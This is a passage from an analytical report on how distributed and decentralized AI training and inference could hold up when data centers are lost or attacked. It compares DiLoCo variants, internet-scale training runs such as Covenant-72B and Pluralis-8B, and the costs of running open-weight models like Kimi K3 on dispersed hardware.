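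The groups could also exchange results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, which raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Adding groups helped less once there were more than eight.

DiLoCo cuts the total traffic by a factor of 500 if the sites exchange results every 500 steps, but they still have to send the entire model at once and then wait for the average. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments. With two fragments and rounds of 100 steps, the sites exchange the first fragment after steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second after steps 150, 250 and so on. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they compress each number they send to four bits, which allows only 16 possible values. The compression didn't noticeably harm the model.

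In simulations of models with up to 100 billion weights, a bandwidth of 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits per second for ordinary training. The sites still had to stay synchronized, so a failure at one could halt the others.

### Learners that don't wait

In April 2026, Google published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which describes a version without this requirement. Each group of chips is a "learner" that trains at its own speed and never waits for the others. A central program, the synchronizer, keeps the shared weights and combines the learners' results.

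Google's researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and updated one at each step. Every learner sends the synchronizer its counts of steps taken and tokens processed. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, has reported. It then collects the fragment from those learners, averages the changes, applies the outer update and sends the result back. It leaves any failed learner out of that average.

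The quorum was usually one, so a single working learner could keep the run going. On its own, this setting harmed the model, because the synchronizer often used results from only one learner at a time. A model with 2 billion weights averaged 25.7 on image-understanding tests, compared with 37.6 when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners. Adding a short grace window, in which other learners could report if there was time to spare, brought the score back to 37.0 and still kept all the chips working.

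The synchronizer also weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its number of tokens per step. If a learner loses half its chips but takes just as many steps, it processes half as many tokens in total and half as many per step, so its weight falls to a quarter.

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly outdated weights, and the next 24 fragments bring it up to date. After a long interruption, it has to copy the weights and the optimizer's running averages from a healthy learner. It stores any updates that arrive during the copying and applies them afterwards.

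### The simulated results and the real ones

Google's most striking numbers come from simulation. The researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year, and that there are 1.2 million chips:

31.5 million seconds per year ÷ 1.2 million chips ≈ 26 seconds between failures

Ordinary synchronous training then had a goodput of 27 percent, meaning that only about a quarter of the available computing time went to useful steps. Elastic training, which drops failed machines and continues with the rest, reached only 58 percent because it still has to pause and reorganize after each failure. Training with eight learners reached 88 percent, and with sixteen it reached 93 percent. The advantage of using several learners shrinks when failures are rarer, as with 150,000 chips, where elastic training reached 88 percent and eight learners reached 98 percent.

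The bandwidth comparison is also simulated. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centers would need 198 billion bits per second with ordinary training and 0.84 billion with the new method. Both figures assume one-second steps and chips that are busy 95 percent of the time. Compressing the numbers sent to four bits accounts for a factor of four in the reduction, and the rest comes from sending a fragment at a time while training continues.

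The need for bandwidth grows with the model but falls if each step takes longer. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with a step every 22 seconds:

0.84 billion × (671 ÷ 5) ÷ 22 ≈ 5 billion bits per second

That is half the capacity of a good business internet connection. This estimate assumes that the method works as well on a model 134 times larger.

The accuracy results come from models that Google actually trained. The announcement gives an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for ordinary training. At 9 billion weights, the largest size compared on benchmarks, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, against 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. These differences are small. The researchers expect the comparison to become more favorable as models grow, but frontier models are much larger than 9 billion weights, and the announcement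 doesn't mention using the method for Gemini.

Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second. The run was more than 20 times faster than synchronous training over the same connections. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve much more bandwidth, as Microsoft has done. The run still shows that the method works over ordinary links between data centers, which matters most for surviving an attack.

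### Losing two of eight sites for good

In Google's simulations, individual chips fail at random and return after a delay. An attacker chooses what to hit, may disable an entire site at once, and may put it out of use for a year or more. The calculation that made AWS's availability zones look safe had the same limitation. Douillard reports that training continued after the loss of entire learners, which is closer to an attack, but those learners also returned.

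Suppose a developer splits a 120-day training run equally across eight sites, with one learner at each. After 60 days, an attack destroys two of the sites, and the developer can't replace them before the run ends.

8 sites × 60 days = 480 site-days of work remaining

480 ÷ 6 sites = 80 days

The run takes 140 days instead of 120. Almost none of the first 60 days' work is lost. Each fragment was updated within the last 24 steps, and a step takes 22 seconds, so the two destroyed sites lose at most about nine minutes of work. If the attack destroyed four sites, the remaining work would take 120 days, and if it destroyed seven, 480 days. A quorum of one would let the last site continue, but the model would be more than a year late and might no longer be worth finishing.

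The original DiLoCo paper suggests that the finished model would be about as good. Douillard and colleagues halved the number of groups from eight to four midway through one run and doubled it from four to eight in another. The two models came out about equally good, so the total amount of computing mattered more than when it was available. Each group had a random sample of the text, though. If a destroyed site held the only copy of some kind of text, the model would learn less from that text. Storing copies at other sites beforehand could prevent this, since text is easy to copy.

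Synchronous training would do nearly as well in this example. If the operators needed two days to restart on the six surviving sites, the run would take 142 days instead of 140. After the lasting loss of one site, most of the protection comes from having six others, and Decoupled DiLoCo only avoids the restart delay.

It helps far more against repeated interruptions. Suppose an enemy can't destroy a site but manages, one day in every three, to cut the power to one of the eight:

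If every site waits for the missing one: 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 33 percent of the computing lost

If the other seven continue: 1 ÷ 3 × 1 ÷ 8 ≈ 4 percent lost

Elastic training would fall somewhere in between. Google's simulations resemble this kind of harassment more closely than they resemble the destruction of a campus, so their goodput results are a better guide to the effects of harassment.

A developer could also add new sites during the run. In another test, Google started with four learners and added four more for part of the training, which shortened the run by a quarter. The new learners don't need identical chips. Google mixed two generations of its own chips, though it didn't report mixing manufacturers. A company like Anthropic, which uses chips from several manufacturers, would have to work out for itself how to train across them.

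Copying everything a new learner needs takes much more bandwidth than training does. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at four bytes per number:

671 billion × 3 numbers per weight × 4 bytes ≈ 8 trillion bytes

8 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second ≈ 1.8 hours

The other learners might have to pause for most of that time, because Google's design doesn't allow a returning learner to be more than 24 steps behind. A pause of an hour or two hardly matters in a run that lasts months.

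### What happens if the synchronizer fails

The synchronizer looks like a weak point because every learner depends on it to stay in agreement with the others. Google's researchers run it on ordinary processors, which they consider highly stable, and split it into one part per learner. If a learner fails, its part of the synchronizer keeps working. They report no test in which the synchronizer itself fails. For extreme failures, they rely on restarting from a checkpoint.

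Separating the learner from its part of the synchronizer protects against a broken AI chip, but not against a strike on a building that holds both. The learners and the synchronizer also share Pathways, the Google system that allocates their hardware.

Losing the synchronizer probably wouldn't stop the run immediately. The learners never wait for it, so they could continue separately while their copies of the model drifted apart. In the 2023 experiments, small models performed only slightly worse when the groups went 1,000 steps without an exchange. At 22 seconds a step, that is about six hours. Nobody has published what happens to a large model when its copies drift apart for several days.

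Protecting the synchronizer would cost an owner much less than protecting a campus. The synchronizer needs no AI chips, and for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 it must store about 5.4 trillion bytes, which fits in the memory of a few large servers. The owner could keep a spare in another city and update it continually. So the synchronizer is a single point of failure only if the owner builds just one, or puts all its parts in one place.

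### Still large enough to find

Some people in AI policy worry that split training will make it harder for governments to know who has enough computing power to train a frontier model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes this concern and notes that multi-gigawatt data centers are easy to track.

The sites companies are connecting in 2026 are also easy to track. The research firm SemiAnalysis follows Meta's five largest campuses building by building, and Kan and colleagues include satellite pictures of one in Iowa that went from nothing to a gigawatt under construction in a year. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would draw hundreds of megawatts. Connecting these sites gives an attacker more places to hit but doesn't hide them.

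Smaller sites might be harder to find. If a developer split the chips at Colossus 2 equally among 16 sites, the computing equipment at each would draw about 78 megawatts, or roughly 94 to 117 with cooling and other overhead. That is close to the size that Epoch AI's researchers can easily miss. Google saw slightly worse results with 16 learners than with eight, though its researchers think larger models and more text would make up for this. But no company is known to be splitting a frontier run among so many sites, and Epoch AI thinks very small sites would offer little benefit except perhaps concealment. An intelligence agency could also look for the chip purchases and grid connections that small sites would still need.

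Dividing a campus makes each target less valuable even if the sites aren't hidden, much as limiting each missile to one warhead would have made each missile a less valuable target. Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, so an eighth of it would be worth about $6 billion. Air defense also becomes more useful if the learners don't wait for one another, because a single weapon that gets through no longer stops the entire run. But eight sites would need eight Patriot batteries instead of one, which would cost about $8 billion, or 17 percent of the value of what they protect.

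## Training over the public internet

A developer worried about losing its eight sites could in principle split the training run much further. Several startups already train models over ordinary internet connections, on machines owned by many different people. These runs have no campus to attack, but the models are small by frontier standards, and most of the runs depend on a few shared services that an attacker could target instead.

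### Four runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in late 2024. Thirty companies and individuals lent it servers in five countries, with at most 14 servers running at once, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Each server had eight H100s and held a full copy of the model. Using DiLoCo, the servers exchanged results every 100 steps and worked alone for about 38 minutes in between. An exchange typically took less than two minutes among American servers and almost eight when the servers spanned three continents.

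Nous Research followed with Consilience 40B, and Covenant AI with Covenant-72B, whose training was open to anyone with suitable hardware. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B mainly on graphics cards sold for gaming and professional design. The operation counts in the table use the same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek-V3, except the count for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis measured. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Guessing scores 25 percent.

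| Model | Date | Weights | Tokens | Operations (billion trillion) | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Nov. 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 60 | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Aug. 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 290 | Approved participants only | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Mar. 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 480 | At least 70, about 17 at once | 67.1 |
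| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 31 | 330 machines, about 60 at once | – |

The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which gave all three models the same test. Consilience did no better than guessing, although its training used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1's, so a large, stable run can evidently still produce a poor model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the Consilience run as proof that training works over the internet at that size, and announces a move to other models.

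Covenant-72B did much better. It slightly beat Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6, though it trailed on some tests of common sense. Meta had trained Llama 2 in data centers on nearly twice as much text, but that model came out in 2023. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Training Covenant-72B took about a seventh as much computing as training DeepSeek-V3.

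Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run of this kind. The startup Macrocosmos has since started training a model with 100 billion weights, which Cruz describes in *Orion-100B*, but stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 1/700 of the computing that Covenant-72B did, so it shows that the software works at that size but didn't produce a finished model.

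### Sending less and correcting later

Sending a full set of changes to Covenant-72B's weights would take nearly six hours at 110 million bits per second, so participants sent only the largest changes. After every 30 training steps, each participant calculated how much each weight had changed, divided these changes into blocks of 4,096 and kept the 64 largest in each block. It sent 2 bits for the value of each change and 12 bits for its position in the block.

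Full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

Sent: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146 times less

Counting the 30 steps between exchanges, that is about 4,400 times less traffic than sending full gradients at every step.

This throws away more than 98 percent of the entries in each round. A weight that needs to move slowly but steadily might never make the top 64, so each participant keeps a record of what it hasn't sent and adds most of it to the next round's changes:

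total = 0.95 × leftover + new change

next leftover = total − what was sent

Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 in every round, and only totals above 0.8 make the top 64. Its total is 0.3 in the first round, 0.585 in the second and 0.856 in the third, when the participant sends it. Any error from compressing the value to 2 bits is also added to the leftover. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes an even coarser method that transforms the changes mathematically and sends only the sign of each selected component.

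Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, which trained a model one seventh the size across three continents, the figure was 83 percent.

But the connections may have been faster than the paper suggests. By the arithmetic above, each participant had to upload about 15.8 billion bits per round. At the stated limit of 110 megabits per second, the upload alone would take 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. The numbers fit if Lidin and colleagues meant megabytes, but the connections would then have been eight times as fast as stated, well beyond what most households have.

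### Splitting the layers

Every Covenant participant had to hold the whole model, which took eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz estimates that renting them costs about $50 an hour. Pluralis instead gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, so a machine with a single consumer card can take part. The model can therefore be much larger than any one machine's memory.

The machines then have to pass intermediate results to one another for every passage of text, and pass gradients back. In Pluralis-8B, the results for one passage would come to:

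4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 16 bits ≈ 336 million bits

At 200 million bits per second, the slowest download speed Pluralis accepted, that takes 1.7 seconds. The model has seven groups of layers, so each passage crosses six such connections in each direction.

Compressing these intermediate results is harder than compressing gradients. Different copies of a model make different errors in their gradients, and *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) points out that these errors can average out. An error in an intermediate result instead goes straight into the layers that follow.

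Pluralis's solution, called Protocol Models, is to build the model so that its intermediate results can vary only in a few directions fixed in advance (*Subspace Networks*, 2025). The sending machine can then send about a hundredth as many numbers, and the receiving machine can reconstruct the rest, just as one number is enough to locate a train on a known track. In Pluralis's experiments, models trained over connections of 80 million bits per second were as good as those trained over connections of 100 billion.

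Pluralis had already used the method in 2025 to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In a separate open run, it trained a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. For Pluralis-8B, machines holding the same layers also averaged a random 5 percent of their weights in the background every 20 steps. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same computing power would have. The model's error on its training text stayed close to that of a comparison run in one place.

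### What would stop such a run

These networks can keep training when they lose a few machines at a time. Machines left the Pluralis-8B run 607 times in 40 days, but training continued at roughly the same speed because others took their places. In tests, the researchers disconnected up to five contributors holding the same layers at once, and the remaining machines kept training. INTELLECT-1 was more fragile. When it lost 4 of 12 servers at once, the team went back to a checkpoint.

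An attacker would do better to target the parts that every machine needs. Only Pluralis's own machines held the first and last groups of layers, and eight of them held the first group. Destroying those eight would have stopped the run, even if every contributor's machine still worked. Pluralis could have restarted on new machines, because it saved a checkpoint to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every eight hours. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. An owner could keep spares of such services, as with Google's synchronizer.

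Pluralis also ran a single program that admitted new machines. Machines already in the run checked one another's credentials without it, so losing it wouldn't have stopped training at once. But the credentials expired after a while, and only that program could renew them.

Machines with many different owners can still be in a few locations. Orion-100B's 48 chips came from several providers but sat in five data centers. The machines that joined Pluralis-8B had a median of 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer, so many of them were probably in data centers too. If most participants rent from the same few cloud companies, an attacker has fewer targets than there are participants.

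An enemy can also join an open network. Macrocosmos's first public run, in June 2025, failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. Covenant AI used a checking program that tested updates on small samples of text and favored those that reduced the model's error. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and the program accepted those from about 17. A government or company training in wartime could instead admit only machines it trusted, but it would then have fewer machines.

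### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning needs much less of this machinery. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a finished model with 32 billion weights, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. The training used more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI.

In each round of the training described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the scattered machines wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. A single trusted cluster then adjusted the weights and sent them out again.

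The scattered machines received weights and returned text, and never had to exchange anything with one another. Sending out the 62-gigabyte file of weights took 14 minutes on average, so the machines worked from weights two rounds out of date. In earlier tests with a much smaller model, weights up to four rounds old did no harm.

Producing the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as adjusting the weights, partly because the team discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts got the same mark. Equal marks don't show which attempts the training should favor, so the machines had to produce more.

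INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8 on a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and got slightly worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so there was less left to gain. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports a much larger improvement for a model with 8.3 billion weights. The model's score on answering biomedical questions by searching research papers rose from 29 to 63 percent. Fourteen Macs in four countries produced the attempts, and one B200 did the training.

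Miahi also made the updates far smaller. The Macs store each weight as one of 256 possible values, and most adjustments are too slight to move a weight from one value to the next. The trainer sends only the weights whose stored value has changed, which is about 110 times less data than a full copy. If the same saving held for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per weight:

671 billion bytes ÷ 110 ≈ 6.1 billion bytes

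6.1 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 million bits per second ≈ 8 minutes

An ordinary home connection could therefore keep up, though few homes have a machine that could hold the model.

If an attack destroyed a tenth of the machines producing attempts, the run would lose about a tenth of its attempts. Destroying the trusted cluster would stop the learning, but hundreds of other machines would already hold recent copies of the weights. Another cluster could resume training from one of those copies after rebuilding the optimizer's running averages. Another weak point in INTELLECT-2 was the central program that assigned the work, which Jaghouar and colleagues call a potential single point of failure.

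Most of the computing in this stage can therefore be dispersed, but somebody still has to pre-train the model the stage starts from. QwQ-32B came from the Chinese company Alibaba, not Prime Intellect's volunteers.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest frontier models. The computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI concluded that these projects were unlikely to catch up this decade.

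The gap seems to have widened since then. Covenant-72B used 8 times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months earlier. That works out at a little under 5-fold a year, no faster than the frontier, and no larger internet run appears to have finished since. The largest frontier run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 500,000 billion trillion operations. If the frontier has kept growing 5-fold a year, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use about ten times that:

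5,000,000 ÷ 480 ≈ 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B

This is a rough figure, since developers no longer say how much computing they use.

Adding participants would narrow the gap less than one might expect. With DiLoCo, Epoch AI notes, going from one group of chips to eight costs as much quality as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again:

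10,000 groups = 8^4.43

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Ten thousand groups would then train a model about as good as one trained on 1,700 groups' worth of chips in one place. Nobody has tested anything close to that number of groups, so the estimate could be well off. The loss depends on how many copies of the model there are, so splitting each copy's layers across several machines should reduce it. If 16 machines share each copy, 10,000 machines make 625 copies and the loss falls to a factor of about 3.5. But Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B both ran at roughly 65 percent of the speed of a cluster in one place, and that slowdown cancels most of the gain.

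To judge how large these networks could become, Epoch AI looked at two older ones. One of them, Folding@home, uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research, and reached 2.43 billion billion operations per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 21,000 billion trillion operations in 100 days, 44 times as many as Covenant-72B used. That would have been enough to train a leading model of 2023 or 2024, but it is only about 1/240 of the estimate for the frontier at the end of 2026.

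The machines that run Bitcoin were worth about $30 billion. They can't train AI models, but they show how much hardware separate owners will buy if the network pays them. In 2025, $30 billion would have bought enough AI hardware for a frontier training run. By late 2026, Colossus 2 alone had cost about $47 billion, so a network with $30 billion of AI hardware would be smaller than the biggest single campus.

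Pluralis-8B had more willing participants than places. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis admitted 208 because it had capped the run at about 60 machines at a time. A network would need vastly more machines to matter at the frontier. Covenant's 17 servers had the computing power of perhaps 340 H100s. If owners around the world contributed 1 percent of all AI chips, the network would have about 370,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a thousand times Covenant's computing power but only a quarter of Colossus 2's.

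## Running a large model on scattered hardware

Volunteers on the internet can't yet train a frontier model, but they don't have to if somebody publishes a finished one. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download (Yicai Global, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and uses 104 billion of them for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Two smaller open-weight models followed. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion, in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and the Chinese delivery company Meituan released those of LongCat-2.5, which has 1.6 trillion, in November (Techkoll, 2026, *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska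 chip*).

### Storing and copying it

Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of only four bits each, or half a byte.

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3 has four times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 but takes up about the same space as DeepSeek-V3 does at two bytes per weight. (Scaling factors stored with the weights add a few percent.) Copying it over a household connection therefore takes about two days as well, but a good business connection needs less than half an hour:

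1.4 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second ≈ 19 minutes

A drive can store the file, but to run the model at a useful speed, the weights have to be in fast memory next to the chips. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes, so it would take 44 of them to hold the weights alone. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data center chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. Dell sells such a server for running K3. The chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the server draws roughly 15 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes. An attacker could not find it in satellite pictures.

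### How fast one copy can answer

To produce a token, the chips have to read from memory every weight that the token uses. That sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, or 52 gigabytes. Eight B300 chips can together read 64,000 gigabytes per second:

64,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,200 tokens per second

Real systems are much slower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared its calculations with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model and found that the chips achieved only about 30 percent of their rated bandwidth. Each step also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which by itself limits one user to 200 tokens per second. Because inference depends so heavily on memory and the links between chips, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes judging hardware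 by them as well as by arithmetic speed.

An RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 gigabytes per second. If each card holds a few of the layers, the cards work on a token one after another, so adding cards makes room for the model without making a single answer any faster:

1,790 ÷ 52 ≈ 34 tokens per second

That is with all the cards in one room. Suppose instead that 50 people each have one card at home, that a message takes 20 milliseconds to get from one home to the next, and that each home uploads at 60 megabits per second. Each token then takes:

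Reading the weights: 52 ÷ 1,790 ≈ 0.03 seconds

Sending 14 kilobytes 50 times: 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 seconds

Travel between homes: 50 × 0.02 = 1 second

The scattered copy produces a little under one token per second. K3 always reasons at some length before it answers, so its responses are long, and one of 5,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half. More bandwidth would hardly help, because nearly all the time is spent on signals travelling between the machines.

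Speculative decoding is a partial remedy. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generation about three times faster in a data center. The homes might gain about as much, because one trip around all 50 would yield several tokens. The response would then take half an hour.

The delay is less of a problem when nobody is waiting. While one home works on one person's token, the other 49 can work on other people's, so the group can handle hundreds of requests at once. Upload speed then limits the group. Each home takes about 2 milliseconds to upload a token, so it can pass on around 500 tokens per second, counting both the text people send in and the text they get back.

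A copy in 50 pieces also has 50 ways to fail. If each home is working 99 percent of the time:

One machine for each piece: 0.99^50 ≈ 61 percent of the time

Two machines for each piece: (1 − 0.01²)^50 ≈ 99.5 percent of the time

Doubling up works well as long as the failures are independent, but then the group needs 100 cards.

### Petals and what followed

In 2022, researchers built a system like this called Petals, which let volunteers each host some of the layers of BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. Borzunov and colleagues reported in *Petals* that 14 servers spread across Europe and North America produced about 0.8 tokens per second. The usual alternative for somebody with one good chip was to keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and load them as needed, which produced at most 0.18 tokens per second.

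The same researchers found that, with 12 simulated servers, raising the round-trip time from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from about 1.2 tokens per second to 0.6. Later, with Llama 2 70B, a smaller model that needed fewer hops, Petals reached about 6 tokens per second. Petals could also keep running when a server dropped out, because the user's computer kept a record of what it had sent to each server and could send the same data to another server with the same layers.

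More recent projects have mostly avoided making users wait on a long chain of distant machines. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect split models across machines for SYNTHETIC-2, a project that produced synthetic training data. Slow individual answers do little harm in that work because only the total output matters. The startup Exo Labs instead kept its machines in one place, and in December 2024 it ran DeepSeek-V3 on eight Mac minis at about 5 tokens per second.

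Splitting one copy of a model among many homes is therefore possible but rarely sensible. An owner who wants the model to survive an attack would do better to put a complete copy in each of several places, since even K3 fits in one server.

### Clouds, servers, gaming cards and phones

How widely an owner can spread complete copies depends on how good the model has to be.

The best models of late 2026 run only in data centers that their developers own or rent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of its capabilities index. Anthropic already uses sites belonging to several companies, so this level of dispersal doesn't reduce quality. An organization that uses models through several clouds can switch when one fails, as many of AWS's customers in the Gulf did.

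The next level is the single server, which can run K3 or any other open-weight model. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap was 5 points by September 1. The gap varies by task. In Moonshot AI's own comparison of K3 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, K3 scored 88.3 and Fable 88.0 on a test of command-line work. On a harder test of operating a computer through its screen, K3 scored 58.3 and Fable 66.1.

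The true gap is probably wider than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that it is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open models 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put them 4 to 7 months behind in an earlier test. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the single server.

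Below that is a desktop computer with one gaming card. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that such a card could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months before, though it warned that the lag in real use may be longer because developers tune small models for benchmarks. In February 2026 the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a small model from Alibaba, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. This suggests a lag near the upper end of that range. By late 2026 a popular choice at this size was Qwen3.8-27B, which got more than 13,000 likes in its first month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

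A model small enough for a phone, with a few billion weights, can be good at reasoning but can't hold many facts. Epoch AI's data includes one such model, Hunyuan-4B, from the Chinese company Tencent. In August 2025 it scored 61 on a test of graduate-level science, about the same as the best Claude model of October 2024, which put it ten months behind. On a broader test of knowledge it scored 52, about the same as Claude 2.1 from November 2023, which put it 21 months behind. Newer phone models may have done better.

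The speeds in this table are upper limits calculated from the bandwidth formula, assuming four-bit weights. The memory bandwidths for the laptop and phone are typical values, and the calculation for Qwen3.8-27B assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token.

| Model and hardware | Size | Read per token | Memory bandwidth | Speed limit, one user | Behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
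| Kimi K3, eight-chip server | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 64,000 GB/s | 1,200 tokens/s | 4–8 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, gaming card | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 130 tokens/s | 6–12 months or more |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, laptop | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 150 GB/s | 100 tokens/s | 10 months or more |
| Hunyuan-4B, phone | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB | 60 GB/s | 29 tokens/s | 10–21 months |

Small models are already widespread. Those with under a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Many of these do narrow jobs such as sorting or searching text, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people keep a capable assistant on their own machine.

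### Why companies serve people from large clusters

All of those speeds are for one user, and serving one user at a time wastes most of the hardware's capacity. The chips have to read the model's weights at each step whether they are serving one person or hundreds, so operators group many people's requests into a batch and read the weights once per step for the whole batch.

Epoch AI works this out for Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. One person's token uses only a few of the model's experts, but with a hundred or more people, somebody needs nearly every expert at each step, so the rack reads almost the whole 500-gigabyte model. For requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and B people at once, the time to serve everybody is whichever of these is longer:

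Reading memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

With 100 people, reading takes longer than the arithmetic, at 919 microseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 people, both take about 1,300 microseconds, and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens per second, six times as many. Beyond 870 people, the arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding more people only makes each of them wait longer. After allowing for real inefficiencies, Epoch AI estimates the rack's maximum output at 400,000 tokens per second. By the same estimates, the 5-millisecond delay would limit ten people to a total of 2,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding, leaving 99.5 percent of the rack's capacity unused.

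Dispersal can make batching less efficient, but efficient batching doesn't require a campus. In Epoch AI's example, all the gains from batching come within one rack. By a rough count, the chips at Colossus 2 would fill about 8,000 such racks, and in principle each could serve K2.6 efficiently from a different building. Companies put them together because one big site is cheaper and they can train on the same chips. An owner who feared attack could disperse inference to sites of a few racks and keep nearly all the efficiency of batching, but would lose most of it by giving every office its own server.

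### Where lost capacity could go

After an attack, the surviving sites would have to take on the work of the lost ones, and they may have little spare capacity because AI chips are still scarce. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Capacity has since turned out to be growing faster, at least for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, but that is still well below the estimated growth in demand.

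Agents make the shortage worse because they process so much text. To generate each new token, the chips must read the KV cache, which stores data the model has computed from all the earlier tokens. In Epoch AI's example, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so 128,000 tokens would need about 4.5 gigabytes per user. SemiAnalysis says long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the cache to slower storage. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests but only 500 million, or one-fortieth as many, for requests with 128,000 tokens of input.

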